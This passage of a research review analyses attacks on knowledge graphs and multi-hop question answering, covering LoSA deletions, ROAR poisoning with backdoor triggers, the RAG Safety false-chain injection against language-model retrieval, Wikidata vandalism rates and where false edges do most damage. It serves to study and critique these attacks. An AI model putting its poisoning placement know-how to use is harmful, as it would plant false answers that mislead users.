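The LoSA attacker does not need to know how MST5 works internally. The attacker translates the target question into SPARQL, runs the query to get the correct answer, and lists every triple that contains this answer and uses a relation from the query. If the list is very long, for example over 200 triples, the attacker takes a random sample. The attacker then deletes triples from the start of the list, up to the budget, and asks the question again. LoSA does not search for the most damaging deletions, so a more careful attacker could probably do better.

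One of the paper's example questions is "Who is the daughter of the person who discovered Radium?", and the answer is Irène Joliot-Curie. The list would include the triple identifying Irène as Marie Curie's child, but also any irrelevant triples about Irène's own children. The triple linking radium to its discoverer would stay in the graph because it does not mention Irène.

Pokharel and colleagues began with 486 questions. They dropped 216 that had no valid query or answer and 62 whose answers were dates, numbers or other non-entities. They ran the attacks for the remaining 208 questions on local copies of both graphs.

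| Triples deleted, at most | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on DBpedia | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Success on Wikidata | 9.8% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

An attack counts as a success here only if MST5 returns a different, non-empty answer. If empty answers also count, the attack succeeds on about 70% of questions on DBpedia and about 60% on Wikidata.

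More deletions can lower the score because an attack counts as a success only if it changes the result without emptying it. Suppose a question has eight correct answers, each of which depends on one triple. After seven deletions, one answer is left, so the attack succeeds. A budget of nine covers all eight triples, so the result is empty and the attack fails. Pokharel and colleagues report that budgets above seven mostly produced empty answers. The exact position of the peak means little, because on Wikidata the difference between 9.8% and 11.4% is about three questions out of 208, and the paper gives no margins of error. Most of the percentages do not match a whole number of questions out of 208, so the number tested may have varied.

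Under the same definition, an attack also counts as a success if it only shortens a list of correct answers. Marie Curie had a second daughter, Ève. If the graph lists both daughters, the query returns both, and deleting Irène's triple leaves only Ève, who is still a correct answer. Because MST5 looks up stored facts, deletions can add a wrong answer only if the query contains something like a negation or a superlative. Most of the successes occurred on complex questions, which included superlatives. The paper does not report how many successes produced wrong answers and how many only shortened a list of correct ones.

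### Whether redundancy protected Wikidata

Pokharel and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on Wikidata mainly to redundancy, meaning that the graph has other routes to an answer after some triples are removed. They did not count these routes, and their figures only partly support the claim. If the totals of 70% and 60% apply to a budget of seven, the results divide roughly as follows.

| Result after the attack | DBpedia | Wikidata |
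|---|---|---|
| Different answer | 33% | 11% |
| No answer | 37% | 49% |
| Same answer | 30% | 40% |

Redundancy should leave more answers unchanged, and Wikidata does have about 10 percentage points more of these. But it also has about 12 points more empty answers, where no route to an answer was left. These empty answers therefore account for more than half of the gap in success rates. A user might notice an empty answer more easily than a wrong one, but redundancy did not preserve the original answer in these cases.

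Redundant facts also help only if the query can use them. If Wikidata records both that Marie is Irène's mother and that Irène is Marie's child, the "mother" triple doesn't help a query that follows only the "child" relation. The two graphs also differed in other ways, since the DBpedia copy was from 2016 and the Wikidata copy from 2020, and MST5 had to generate different queries for each. A direct test would compute the resilience of each answer on both graphs and check whether it predicts which answers survive.

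The deletions had little effect on untargeted questions. MST5's F1 score, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers returned, was 0.985 on these questions after three deletions and 0.978 after seven. But a benchmark of a few hundred questions on scattered subjects rarely uses the same triple twice, so these scores are weak evidence of how deletions would affect users who ask several questions about the same person or place.

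### False edits in Wikidata

The LoSA attacker can delete facts at will, which is plausible on Wikidata because anyone can edit it, even without an account. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) examined Wikidata's full edit history from October 2012 to November 2014. Bots made most of the edits, but people made 24 million. About 200 trusted users can roll back an editor's latest changes to an entry with a single click, and are supposed to do so only for vandalism and test edits. They had rolled back 103,205 of the manual edits, or 0.4%. Heindorf and colleagues checked 1,000 of these by hand and judged 86% to be vandalism.

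The rate was lower over a longer period. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) reports 198,000 rollbacks among 82.7 million manual edits up to June 2016, or 0.2%. By comparison, about 7% of edits in a hand-checked Wikipedia sample were vandalism. Only 92,000 of the rolled-back Wikidata edits affected triples or links to Wikipedia articles. Most of the others changed names and descriptions, which does not alter links between entities.

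Rollbacks miss many cases of vandalism. In 2015, Heindorf and colleagues also checked 1,000 edits that nobody had visibly reverted and found that 11 were vandalism. At that rate, the longer record would contain about 800,000 uncounted cases, four times as many as the rollbacks. With only 11 cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 450,000 to 1.6 million. Later editors may have corrected many of these false entries by hand, so fewer may have remained in the graph.

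Some false facts in knowledge graphs reach the public. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone vandalised the Wikidata entry for Bulgaria in 2017. iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop hit of the time. The question involved only a single link, so one false triple was enough to produce the wrong answer.

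It is less clear how long false entries last. A small study in The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, estimated that half of the vandalism on English Wikipedia lasted four minutes or less, while a tenth lasted months or years. These figures are old and do not cover Wikidata. For Wikidata, Trokhymovych and colleagues report only that vandalism lasts more than twice as long in non-English text as in English text.

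How long a false edit survives matters most for systems that work from a copy of the graph. If an operator copies Wikidata once a week, a false edit made at a random moment and removed after four minutes has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the copy. An edit that lasts a month will be in at least four copies. An attacker who knows the schedule could make the edit just before the copy, and then four minutes might be enough.

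### How editors catch false facts

Wikidata receives about ten edits per second, too many for people to check one by one. Since 2016, software called ORES has scored edits for signs of vandalism. It relies mostly on information about the editor and the edit, with a few simple checks of the content. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a replacement that turns each changed triple into words and uses a language model to assess it. A second program combines this assessment with information about the editor. In their test, volunteers would have to review 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% for ORES.

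That 99% refers to edits that someone later reverted. A false fact that nobody noticed counts as a good edit in both the training and test data. To reduce this problem, Trokhymovych and colleagues had an experienced editor judge a sample of edits, and the results were similar. But a plausible false triple planted by an attacker, such as "Brickerbot is mitigated by credential reset", may fool an editor who does not know the subject. The vandalism in the records is probably easier to spot than a carefully chosen false fact.

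In the same data, editors reverted 35% of the edits that removed something and 11% of those that added something, which suggests that deletions attract more attention. Both figures are far above the real rates because the dataset includes all the reverted edits but only a sample of the others. Honest mistakes may also explain part of the difference. Even so, the difference supports the usual assumption that adding facts is the easier attack, and it suggests that LoSA's deletions would be harder to keep in place on the live Wikidata than on a private copy.

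### What vandalism records say about planned attacks

The records show that outsiders can change triples in a major public graph and that some of their changes last. They contain much less evidence of planned attacks. Pokharel and colleagues write that coordinated misinformation campaigns have targeted Wikidata, but their cited source is a list of political editing incidents on Wikipedia. The vandalism studies do not document a campaign to plant false triples either.

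Most of the vandalism that Heindorf and colleagues found in 2015 looks like the work of isolated pranksters. In 70% of cases, it was the only vandalism in the entry's history. The most vandalised entry was for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, with 47 cases in about two years, and the entries for the boy band One Direction and the singer Justin Bieber were also near the top. Adding ROAR's 100 false facts to a single entry might stand out by contrast, although ROAR can also spread them over neighbouring entries.

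There is also no measurement of how vandalism affects multi-hop answers. An edit count gives the same weight to a change in an obscure entry that no query passes through as to one that corrupts thousands of answers. The 2015 and 2017 collections of rolled-back edits are public, so researchers could restore the false triples to an old copy of Wikidata, run the same complex queries with and without them, and count the answers that change. This would measure only the effect of ordinary vandalism, which may be far less harmful than triples chosen to change a particular answer.

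The fact that people can edit Wikidata is also weak evidence that they can edit other graphs. The medical graph in the ROAR experiments came from curated data for drug research, and a company's own graph of security incidents may have no public editors.

### Random errors in single-link prediction

Many errors in knowledge graphs are accidental, but according to *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, most research on the reliability of embeddings has focused on deliberate attacks and left noise and missing information largely unexplored.

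In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested five link predictors on five graphs. They corrupted 1% to 64% of the training examples by replacing either the head entity or the relation with a random one. For example, they might replace Einstein with Laplace in an example about birthplaces, so that the model learns that Laplace was born in Ulm. On four of the graphs, nearly all the models were clearly less accurate at 32% and 64% corruption. On FB15k-237, the Freebase benchmark, two models already did noticeably worse at 8%. On the fifth graph, NELL, the errors had little effect, and small amounts improved the scores of four models. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the errors kept those models from memorising their training data.

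The paper's procedure may make random errors look less harmful than they are. As described, it picks new errors for each batch of training examples, so the model may see a particular false fact only once. A false triple stored in the graph would come up in each of the 100 passes these models made through the data.

The percentage of corrupted examples can also be misleading. In another test, Kapoor and colleagues inverted training labels, marking every correct answer as wrong and every wrong answer as correct. Inverting 0.1% of the examples brought MRR close to zero on the three larger graphs. But on WN18RR, a WordNet benchmark with about 87,000 training triples, each inverted example adds more than 40,000 false facts, so inverting 0.1% adds about 3.5 million.

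Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DrKGC*, tested a newer kind of link predictor, which gives a language model a list of candidate answers and information from the surrounding graph. They replaced 20% of WN18RR's training triples with random false ones. MRR fell by 7.9%, and the share of questions whose right answer ranked first fell by 7.6%.

Both studies tested only single links. Neither used a graph with random errors to train Query2Box, GQE or any newer system for complex queries.

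### Errors in graphs used for multi-hop questions

Some evidence on multi-hop questions comes from systems that use a language model to extract a graph from documents, then use the graph to find the passages that answer a question. *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these retrieval systems on graphs built by five language models of different strength. On the HotpotQA benchmark, HippoRAG2 had an F1 score of 66.2% when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite built the graph, but only 22.8% when the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did. The gap was smaller on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the scores were 58.6% and 47.8%. The smaller model both missed facts and got facts wrong, so these results do not show which kind of error did more harm.

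Ma and colleagues tested false and missing facts separately by introducing errors into graphs built by GPT-4o-mini, at rates from 10% to 50%. For false facts, they made changes such as moving Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris, or making Mary Shelley her son's child instead of his mother. For missing facts, they removed information such as the triple that names Hemingway as the author of *The Old Man and the Sea*. They introduced the errors either throughout the graph or only within two hops of the entities named in the question. The older systems lost accuracy in all four kinds of test, and generally lost more when the errors were close to the question. The paper shows these losses only as curves, without exact figures.

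Ma and colleagues explain that errors spread over the whole graph are less likely to fall on the path to the answer, which is plausible but does not fully fit their procedure. Each eligible triple has the same chance of becoming an error in the local and whole-graph versions, so the area around the question should contain about as many errors in both. In the local version, however, a false fact points to another entity near the question, which may make it more distracting. The local deletions also favour triples that connect different parts of the path. How the researchers chose the errors may therefore matter as much as how close the errors were to the question.

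CS-RAG, the system Ma and colleagues designed, was almost unaffected even at an error rate of 50%. When the graph gives no clear answer for one step of a question, CS-RAG searches the original documents. The researchers had altered only the graph, so the documents still contained the correct information. An attacker who plants a false story in the documents, as in the attacks Liang and colleagues studied, could corrupt both the documents and the graph.

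Automatically built graphs also contain errors that are neither random nor malicious. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) shows that extraction software can turn one article on butterflies into separate entries for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". A chain of facts breaks if one fact leads to "butterfly" and the next starts from "butterflies". Merging the entries would repair the chain but could create false facts, for instance that all butterflies lay eggs. The paper compares graphs built by different methods, so its results show how systems cope with realistic flaws but not how much damage a given number of errors does.

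### Why random errors say little about chosen ones

Random errors rarely fall where an attacker would put them. Xiao and colleagues replaced 20% of the triples in WN18RR, which put about 17,400 false triples in a graph with 40,943 entities. If the errors are spread evenly, the average entity appears in fewer than one of them. ROAR concentrates 100 false triples around a single anchor, and on ROAR's own WordNet graph this put the attacker's answer in the top five for half of the targeted questions. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but the random test used about 170 times as many false triples and reduced the model's MRR by less than 10%.

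Random errors and targeted attacks differ just as much for a system that looks up stored facts. WN18RR has about 450,000 possible head-relation pairs. If 17,400 false triples are spread evenly over them, the first hop of a given query has about a 4% chance of gaining a false edge, while an attacker can guarantee one by adding a single triple.

In an embedding system, random errors also partly cancel out. Suppose each false fact alone would move an entity's vector by one unit. If 100 of them push in random directions, the vector typically ends up about √100 = 10 units away, but if an attacker chooses 100 that all push in the same direction, it moves 100 units. Real training is more complicated, but this is one reason a model can tolerate many random errors and still be vulnerable to a few chosen by an attacker.

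As in the ROAR experiments, average scores can hide much worse answers to a few questions. Someone who wants to change the answer to one question about Mirai needs to affect only that question.

The same reasoning applies to deletions. Suppose the answer to a two-hop question can be reached through five intermediate entities, and each route uses two triples of its own. If 20% of the triples in the graph are deleted at random, each route stays intact with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and breaks with probability 0.36. The chance that all five break is 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%. An attacker who knows the routes can break all five with five deletions, which is within the budget of most of the LoSA experiments.

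## Are multi-hop queries more fragile than single links?

No study appears to have tested attacks on both single-link and longer queries in the same system with the same budget. Indirect evidence suggests that whether longer queries are more fragile depends on what the attacker changes and what the attacker wants to achieve. A longer chain has more places where an attacker can break a true answer, but each extra branch adds a condition that a false answer must meet.

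### More links that can fail

A 3p answer depends on three links, and a mistake in any of them can spoil it. If each link fails independently with probability f, a query with k links fails with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For f = 0.1, this is 10% for one link, 19% for two and 27% for three. The formula fits random errors best. An attacker who may change only one triple cannot break three links but can choose the weakest of them. Then f is the chance that one change can break a given link, and the formula gives the chance that at least one link can be broken this way.

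The formula also assumes that only one route leads to the answer, which is often wrong. A broken link does less harm when the graph contains close substitutes for it. Abbasi and Heindorf give the example of a query for films distributed by subsidiaries of Time Warner. One correct answer is *The Animatrix*, but the graph lacks the fact that its distributor, Warner Home Video, is a subsidiary. CQD still gives the film a high score, because the graph lists 14 other subsidiaries that probably have similar vectors.

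In query embeddings, errors also build up from hop to hop, and ROAR's results seem to confirm that this helps an attacker. Xi and colleagues grouped their cyber-threat questions by the number of paths from anchors to answer and by the length of the longest path. With the number of paths fixed, the attack became more effective as the longest path grew. They explain that a long path constrains the answer less because of these accumulated errors.

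This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the trigger was a short path and the paths that grew longer were the question's other branches, which carry the true evidence. The result suggests that a less precise branch does less to counteract a poisoned one, but not that a long chain is itself easier to poison. Planted facts generally became less effective when Xi and colleagues lengthened the trigger, although the researchers changed the trigger's anchor at the same time.

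The LoSA experiments also seem to show that complex questions are more fragile. Pokharel and colleagues report that their successful attacks mainly involved questions that combine several facts. These included comparisons (such as "longest" or "oldest"), conjunctions (such as films by a certain director with a certain actor), and relational questions that pass through family ties or organisations. They argue that an attacker can spoil a chain of facts by breaking it at any one point.

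The paper does not report how many of the 208 questions were of each type, so a reader cannot tell whether complex questions failed more often or were just more common. The scoring also makes complex questions look more fragile, because it counts an empty answer as a failed attack. If someone deletes the only triple that names France's capital, the system returns nothing and the attack counts as a failure. But deleting the length of the longest river counts as a success, because the system then returns the second longest. Superlative questions could therefore make up most of the successes even if simple questions broke just as easily. The experiment also did not test the claim about "any single point", because LoSA deletes only triples that contain the answer.

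### Extra branches

Adding branches had the opposite effect to adding length. With the length of the longest path fixed, ROAR became less effective as the number of paths grew. Xi and colleagues reason that each path further constrains the answer, so disturbing one path matters less. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for intersections.

However, the published results by query shape come from ROAR-co, the version that both plants facts and adds up to two misleading conditions to each question. Two misleading conditions make up half of the evidence in a question with two true conditions but only a third in a question with four. Extra branches could therefore dilute the misleading conditions without much weakening the planted facts. Xi and colleagues do not report results by shape for planted facts alone. They tested the effect of shape only on cyber-threat questions, always with Query2Box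 as the victim.

Branches offer less protection when a link is missing. Abbasi and Heindorf measured how much each link of a query contributes to the rank that CQD gives an answer. Their method, CQD-SHAP, runs the query with every combination of prediction and lookup for its links. It then averages how many places the answer gains when a given link switches from lookup to prediction. This average is a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among players.

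To check the scores, they switched the most important link back to lookup and recorded the drop in MRR. On FB15k-237, the drop was 15.2 percentage points for 2p queries and 11.1 for 3p, but 26.3 for 2i and 37.1 for 3i. They explain that a chain can often reach the answer by another route, while every branch of an intersection filters the answers. Part of the difference may arise because CQD is usually more accurate on intersections, so its MRR can fall further.

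This test didn't involve an attack on the graph, but switching a link to lookup resembles a deletion more than an addition, because the system can no longer guess a missing fact. Under exact execution, too, removing an answer from an intersection takes fewer changes than adding an unrelated one. Extra branches therefore probably make it easier for an attacker to remove a true answer but harder to insert a false one.

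### One more hop in the same graph

Two pairs of question types in the ROAR experiments come closest to a controlled comparison. Mitigation questions add one hop to vulnerability questions, and treatment questions add one hop to diagnosis questions. The table shows how much planted facts alone raised the MRR of a forced answer or lowered that of the true answer.

| Graph and goal | Shorter question | Longer question | Shorter, wrong type of surrogate | Longer, wrong type of surrogate |
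|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats, force an answer | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Medical, force an answer | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Cyber threats, lower the true answer | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Medical, lower the true answer | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Results for the longer question changed more in three of the four rows. The same three rows show this pattern when the attacker's surrogate is the wrong type of model, but this isn't independent confirmation because the graphs, victims, triggers and wrong answers are the same.

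The effect of an extra hop varies widely. It doubled the rise in the forced answer's MRR on the medical graph but added only 0.02 on the cyber-threat graph, a difference that another training run might erase. When the goal was to lower the true answer's rank, the extra hop helped the attacker on the cyber-threat graph and hindered it on the medical graph. Different starting scores do not explain this reversal, because it also appears in the percentage drops. On the cyber-threat graph, planted facts removed 60% of the true answer's MRR on mitigation questions, which have the extra hop, and 36% on vulnerability questions. On the medical graph, they removed 12% on treatment questions, which have the extra hop, and 35% on diagnosis questions.

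Xi and colleagues attribute the contrast to graph structure. On average, each treatment connects to 16.2 diagnoses, while each mitigation connects to 0.64 vulnerabilities. They do not explain why this matters, but exact execution suggests a reason. A false answer needs only one route, so a treatment connected to many diagnoses is easy to reach. Removing a true answer requires breaking every route to it, so the same connections make the right treatment harder to remove. If each mitigation belongs to a single vulnerability, the last hop mostly carries forward the effects of earlier hops, and the two types of question should behave similarly.

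This account fits the figures for forced answers better than those for true answers on the cyber-threat graph, where performance fell noticeably more on the longer question. Also, mitigations connect to an average of 0.64 vulnerabilities each, so at least 36% connect to none, and the one-to-one pattern that Xi and colleagues describe can hold for at most 64%.

Two graphs are too few to test the explanation, especially since the attacked model was Query2Box on one and GQE on the other. The wrong answer the attacker wanted also changes within each pair. For example, it was "cold" for the diagnosis and "throat lozenges" for the treatment, and one may have been easier to reach. A better test would use only treatment questions and group them by the number of diagnoses that connect to the answer. If the explanation is right, forcing an answer should become easier as that number rises, and displacing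 one should become harder.

The effect of an extra hop also depends on the attack. The stronger of the two attacks that Xi and colleagues adapted from link prediction had a larger effect on the longer question in only one of four comparisons. In that case, it raised the wrong answer's MRR by 0.19 when forcing a treatment, compared with 0.13 when forcing a diagnosis. On the cyber-threat graph, it raised the wrong answer's MRR by 0.03 for vulnerability questions and not at all for mitigation questions, possibly because this attack, unlike ROAR, ignores the hops between the anchor and the answer. A longer query that looks robust against a crude attack may therefore still be fragile against a better one.

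### What attacks on single links can be compared with

Changing a single triple can be enough to disrupt a link prediction. In *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can delete or add one triple for each fact it targets. A language model receives nearby triples as a multiple-choice question and picks the one that seems to support the target most. The attacker then either deletes that triple or adds a copy in which a misleading entity replaces one of the original two. In tests on four link predictors and two benchmarks, this attack usually did more damage than the strongest earlier attacks that also had no access to the predictor's internals.

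This does not show that single links are more fragile than the queries in the ROAR experiments, because Li and colleagues give the attacker a new triple for every target. The ROAR attacker planted 100 facts for about 1,800 test questions, or one for every 18, although all questions of a given type shared an anchor.

The starting ranks also differed. Li and colleagues attacked only facts that all four link predictors had ranked first, so those facts could only fall in rank. In ROAR's backdoor attacks, the wrong answer started far down the list and had to move above many others.

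An attack's effect also depends on whether it adds or deletes triples. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* tested seven link predictors and found that most withstood added triples better than deleted ones, but TransE was an exception. ROAR only adds facts and LoSA only deletes them, so a difference between their results could come from the type of change as easily as from the type of query.

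### Benchmarks that turn long queries into short ones

Standard benchmarks might give a misleading comparison of how much the same planted false facts damage one-hop (1p) and three-hop (3p) queries, because most 3p queries in these benchmarks require the system to predict only one link.

Gregucci and colleagues demonstrate this with a query for actors in films that were shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray. To find Kirsten Dunst, a system has to predict only one link on the path through *Spider-Man 2*, because the training graph already contains the other two. To find Andy Serkis, it has to predict all three links on the path through *King Kong*. Both count as answers to an ip query, but finding Dunst is in practice a link-prediction problem.

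For every answer in two standard benchmarks, they looked for the route with the fewest missing links. The table gives the share of answers that needed only one predicted link and the share that needed every link predicted.

| Shape | FB15k-237, one link | FB15k-237, every link | NELL995, one link | NELL995, every link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 98.1% | 1.9% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 3p | 97.2% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 0.1% |
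| 2i | 96.0% | 4.0% | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 3i | 91.6% | 0.2% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| ip | 96.7% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| pi | 86.8% | 0.2% | 49.5% | 0.9% |

Average scores therefore barely reflect performance on queries that need several predictions. On 3p queries over FB15k-237, GNN-QE had an overall MRR of 11.8%, with 12.0% on answers with one missing link and 4.8% on answers with three. On ip queries, the corresponding scores were 19.2% and 3.4%.

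The same imbalance could hide fragility under attack. In a typical 3p query, two of the three links are stored facts, and a system such as QTO gives each of them the maximum score. If planted facts do damage by distorting predictions, they can distort only one here, as in a 1p query. Chains might then appear as robust as single links in a poisoning test only because hardly any of the test queries require more than one prediction. This reasoning doesn't apply to deletions, because the stored links in a long query give an attacker more facts to delete.

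It is unclear how much this problem affects the ROAR results, because Xi and colleagues wrote their own questions and do not report how many links each one was missing.

Gregucci and colleagues built new benchmarks, marked "+H", that balance the number of predictions answers require. For example, the 3p answers are split equally among those that require one, two and three predictions. On FB15k-237+H, all seven systems they tested scored lower on 3p than on 2p, and higher on 3i than on 2i. GNN-QE's MRR was 42.8% on 1p, 5.2% on 2p and 4.0% on 3p, but rose from 6.0% on 2i to 8.8% on 3i and 20.0% on queries with four branches. This resembles ROAR's pattern, in which attacks are more effective on longer queries and less effective on queries with more branches. However, these scores measure accuracy on a clean graph, not fragility under attack, and a system that rarely ranks the true answer highly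 has little accuracy for an attacker to reduce.

The effect of a single link also shrinks on these benchmarks. When Abbasi and Heindorf repeated their test on FB15k-237+H, switching the most important link from prediction to lookup still lowered MRR more on intersections (9.1 points on 3i queries) than on chains (2.2 points on 3p). They point out that restoring or removing one prediction matters less when the query depends on several.

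### How much the learned part adds on long chains

A comparison with query relaxation gives more evidence that neural systems have trouble with longer queries. *Counting Still Counts* relaxes queries with a method that needs no training. To find the country where the baseball player Aaron Judge's team is based, it replaces Judge with any player and counts the paths from players through teams to each country. The country with the most paths ranks first. If countries tie, the method relaxes the query further.

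On single links in FB15k-237+H, this method's MRR was 31.5%, well below GNN-QE's 42.8%. On 3p queries, it scored 3.9%, almost the same as GNN-QE's 4.0% and slightly above QTO's 3.7%. The advantage does not always disappear on longer queries, since QTO kept a clear lead on 3p queries in NELL995+H, with 8.0% against 5.2%. The paper suggests that neural systems' errors propagate along longer paths.

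Always picking the better of the QTO and path-counting rankings for each query would improve on QTO alone by about 48% for 3p queries and 34% for 2p, compared with 26% for 2i, 19% for 3i and 9% for 1p, averaged over three benchmarks. These percentages exaggerate the effect of length, because QTO scores so low on chains. The absolute gain would be at most 2.3 points on 3p queries and at least 2.4 points on single links.

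None of these tests involved false facts. They show that long chains are hard for current systems and that simple path counts contain useful information the systems miss. An attacker can also change path counts, so adding them to these systems would not necessarily make the answers more robust.

Failures on multi-step questions can also begin before the reasoning model runs. When *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* reworded questions without changing the graph, accuracy on the ComplexWebQuestions benchmark fell by 52.22 percentage points. Of these, 52.08 came from the step that selects which part of the graph to search.

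### An experiment that would decide the matter

The cleanest test would use queries of different shapes that share the same link. For example, "Which malware targets BusyBox?" can be a 1p query, the first hop of 2p and 3p chains, or one branch of 2i and 3i queries. Researchers could plant one false triple about BusyBox, retrain the system and ask all five queries. The budget, graph and training run would then be the same for every shape.

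They would need to repeat this for several hundred anchors, with budgets of 1, 5, 20 and 100 triples and several training runs for each. Retraining on the unchanged graph would show how much the rankings move by chance. They should test additions separately from deletions, and forced answers separately from displaced ones. A second version should let the attacker choose the best triples for each query shape, because a false fact that works well against a single link may work poorly against a chain.

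The queries should come from a balanced benchmark, so that the results can be split by the number of missing links. Comparisons should use queries whose true and false answers had similar ranks before the attack and similar numbers of connections in the graph. The medical results from ROAR suggest that, without this matching, the effect of a densely connected answer could be mistaken for an effect of query length. The attacked models should include Query2Box, to connect the results with ROAR, as well as CQD and QTO, both built on the same link predictor. Any difference between CQD and QTO would then come from how they use the links, not from the quality of the link scores.

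Single-link results would provide a baseline for judging chains. Suppose the false triple about BusyBox makes the system fail on 10% of the 1p queries it had answered correctly. If a chain only passes the damage on, the same triple should also make it fail on about 10% of the 3p queries. A higher rate would mean that later hops amplify the damage, and a lower rate would mean that they reduce it. If the attacker can instead choose which of three equally vulnerable links to attack, the expected rate is 27%, and only a higher rate would show that chains are more fragile than their separate links.

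## Where in the graph a false edge does most damage

No study appears to have planted the same number of false edges at different points of the same query and compared the results. Each published attack uses one position or mixes several. Comparing positions therefore requires combining theoretical predictions for each one with results from separate experiments.

The three-hop question "Who publishes the mitigations for the malware that targets BusyBox?" leads from BusyBox to a piece of malware, then to a mitigation, then to a publisher. In a lookup, the number of paths into a false edge (its fan-in) and out of it (its fan-out) determine its effect.

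| Position | Example of a false edge | Questions it affects | Wrong answers it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the anchor | (BusyBox, target-by, Emotet) | only those that start from BusyBox | every publisher of a mitigation for Emotet |
| At an intermediate entity | (Mirai, mitigate-by, antivirus scan) | those about any product that Mirai targets | every publisher of antivirus scans |
| Next to the answer | (credential reset, published-by, Acme) | those about any product whose malware a credential reset mitigates | Acme only |

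The fourth candidate is a hub, an entity with unusually many links. A hub can sit anywhere on the chain, so an edge next to the anchor may also connect to a hub. These counts are a weaker guide to damage in embedding systems, because there a false edge does its damage by shifting vectors.

### Next to the anchor

Every false fact that ROAR plants must begin at the trigger's anchor or at an entity linked to it. Xi and colleagues say that this maximises the effect on the query, but they report no test of the rule. Their 2021 version planted facts around both the anchor and the target answer, and neither paper compares the two positions. ROAR's results show that false facts near the anchor can work, but they don't establish whether that is the best place for them.

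The anchor has the practical advantage that the attacker knows it in advance, while the entities further along the chain may depend on what else the user asks. Xi and colleagues expect ROAR to fail when a system has to find the chain between two given entities, because the attacker would need to know the chain to disturb the entities on it.

Xi and colleagues came closest to testing position in an experiment on trigger length. They used three anchors in the cyber-threat graph, each at a different distance from the answer.

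| Trigger starts from | Hops to a vulnerability | Hops to a mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, a product | 1 | 2 |
| CAPEC-22, an attack pattern | 2 | 3 |
| T1550.001, an attack technique | 3 | 4 |

Planted facts generally became less effective as the trigger grew longer. Xi and colleagues explain that the facts sit around the anchor, so their influence fades on the way to the answer. The version of ROAR that also adds misleading conditions remained more effective. With T1550.001 as the anchor, it gave the wrong answer an MRR of at least 0.30 and a HIT@5 of at least 0.44. With Chrome, the MRR was 0.61 for vulnerabilities and 0.72 for mitigations, and HIT@5 was just over 0.7 for both.

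The placement rule may explain part of why the attack weakens with longer triggers. With a two-hop trigger, Chrome's neighbours include its vulnerabilities, so ROAR can add a fact that links a vulnerability directly to the wrong mitigation. With a trigger of three or four hops, the entity just before the answer is normally too far from the anchor for the rule to allow this. If the attack weakened because it could no longer reach the last hop, placing the fact later in the chain would work better for long chains.

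Besides distance, the three anchors differ in their category, the first relation in their chains, and probably their number of facts. A cleaner test would keep T1550.001 and the four-hop trigger, and move the same number of false facts one hop at a time towards the answer.

### At an intermediate entity

A false edge can build on true facts if it starts at an entity the query already reaches. The attack in *RAG Safety* uses this against systems where a language model answers from retrieved triples, adding a false last link to chains of real facts. GPT-4 proposes five plausible wrong answers to a question, and a second language model, trained on the graph, suggests chains of relations to follow. If the graph has too few suitable starting points for the last link, the attacker picks a random entity and adds two edges, one from the question's entity to the random entity and another from there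 to the wrong answer.

One of the paper's examples asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. A true edge links Bachelet to Chile, and false edges link Chile to Italian, Portuguese, French, German and Dutch. Before the attack, the system answered "Spanish". Afterwards it answered "Italian", "German", "French" and "Spanish", in that order. It also retrieved the Portuguese and Dutch edges, but the language model left those languages out of its answer.

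The attack could add 20 triples per question, four for each wrong answer. As a baseline, the researchers also added 20 triples per question by taking triples about the question's entity and replacing the other entity at random. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of Freebase questions for the most affected system, which retrieves whole chains of facts.

| Questions | No attack | Random edges at the question's entity | Completed false chains |
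|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 54.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |

The choice of relation and answer probably explains most of this large difference, rather than the intermediate position. The completed chains use a relevant relation and a plausible wrong answer, while most random edges have neither. A one-hop chain has no intermediate entity, so on one-hop questions both attacks attach their edges to the question's entity. About 65% of WebQSP questions need only one hop, compared with 41% of ComplexWebQuestions questions, yet the gap between the attacks is wider on WebQSP.

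In a test that varied the number of false triples added per wrong answer, the damage grew with each additional triple up to four, then levelled off. The system retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions. Once the system has retrieved a complete false chain, further copies seem to add little.

The researchers attacked a separate piece of Freebase for each question, so the experiment does not measure the harm to other questions. In a shared graph, the false edge from Chile to Italian would affect every question about Chile's languages, including those that don't mention Bachelet.

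### Next to the answer

The LoSA attack worked at this end of the chain, deleting triples that contain the correct answer. Pokharel and colleagues also measured how these deletions changed three kinds of centrality, which are scores for how important an entity is in the whole graph. PageRank is high for entities that receive links from other important entities, and eigenvector centrality follows a similar idea. Betweenness measures how often an entity lies on the shortest paths between others:

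betweenness of v = sum over all pairs s, t of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

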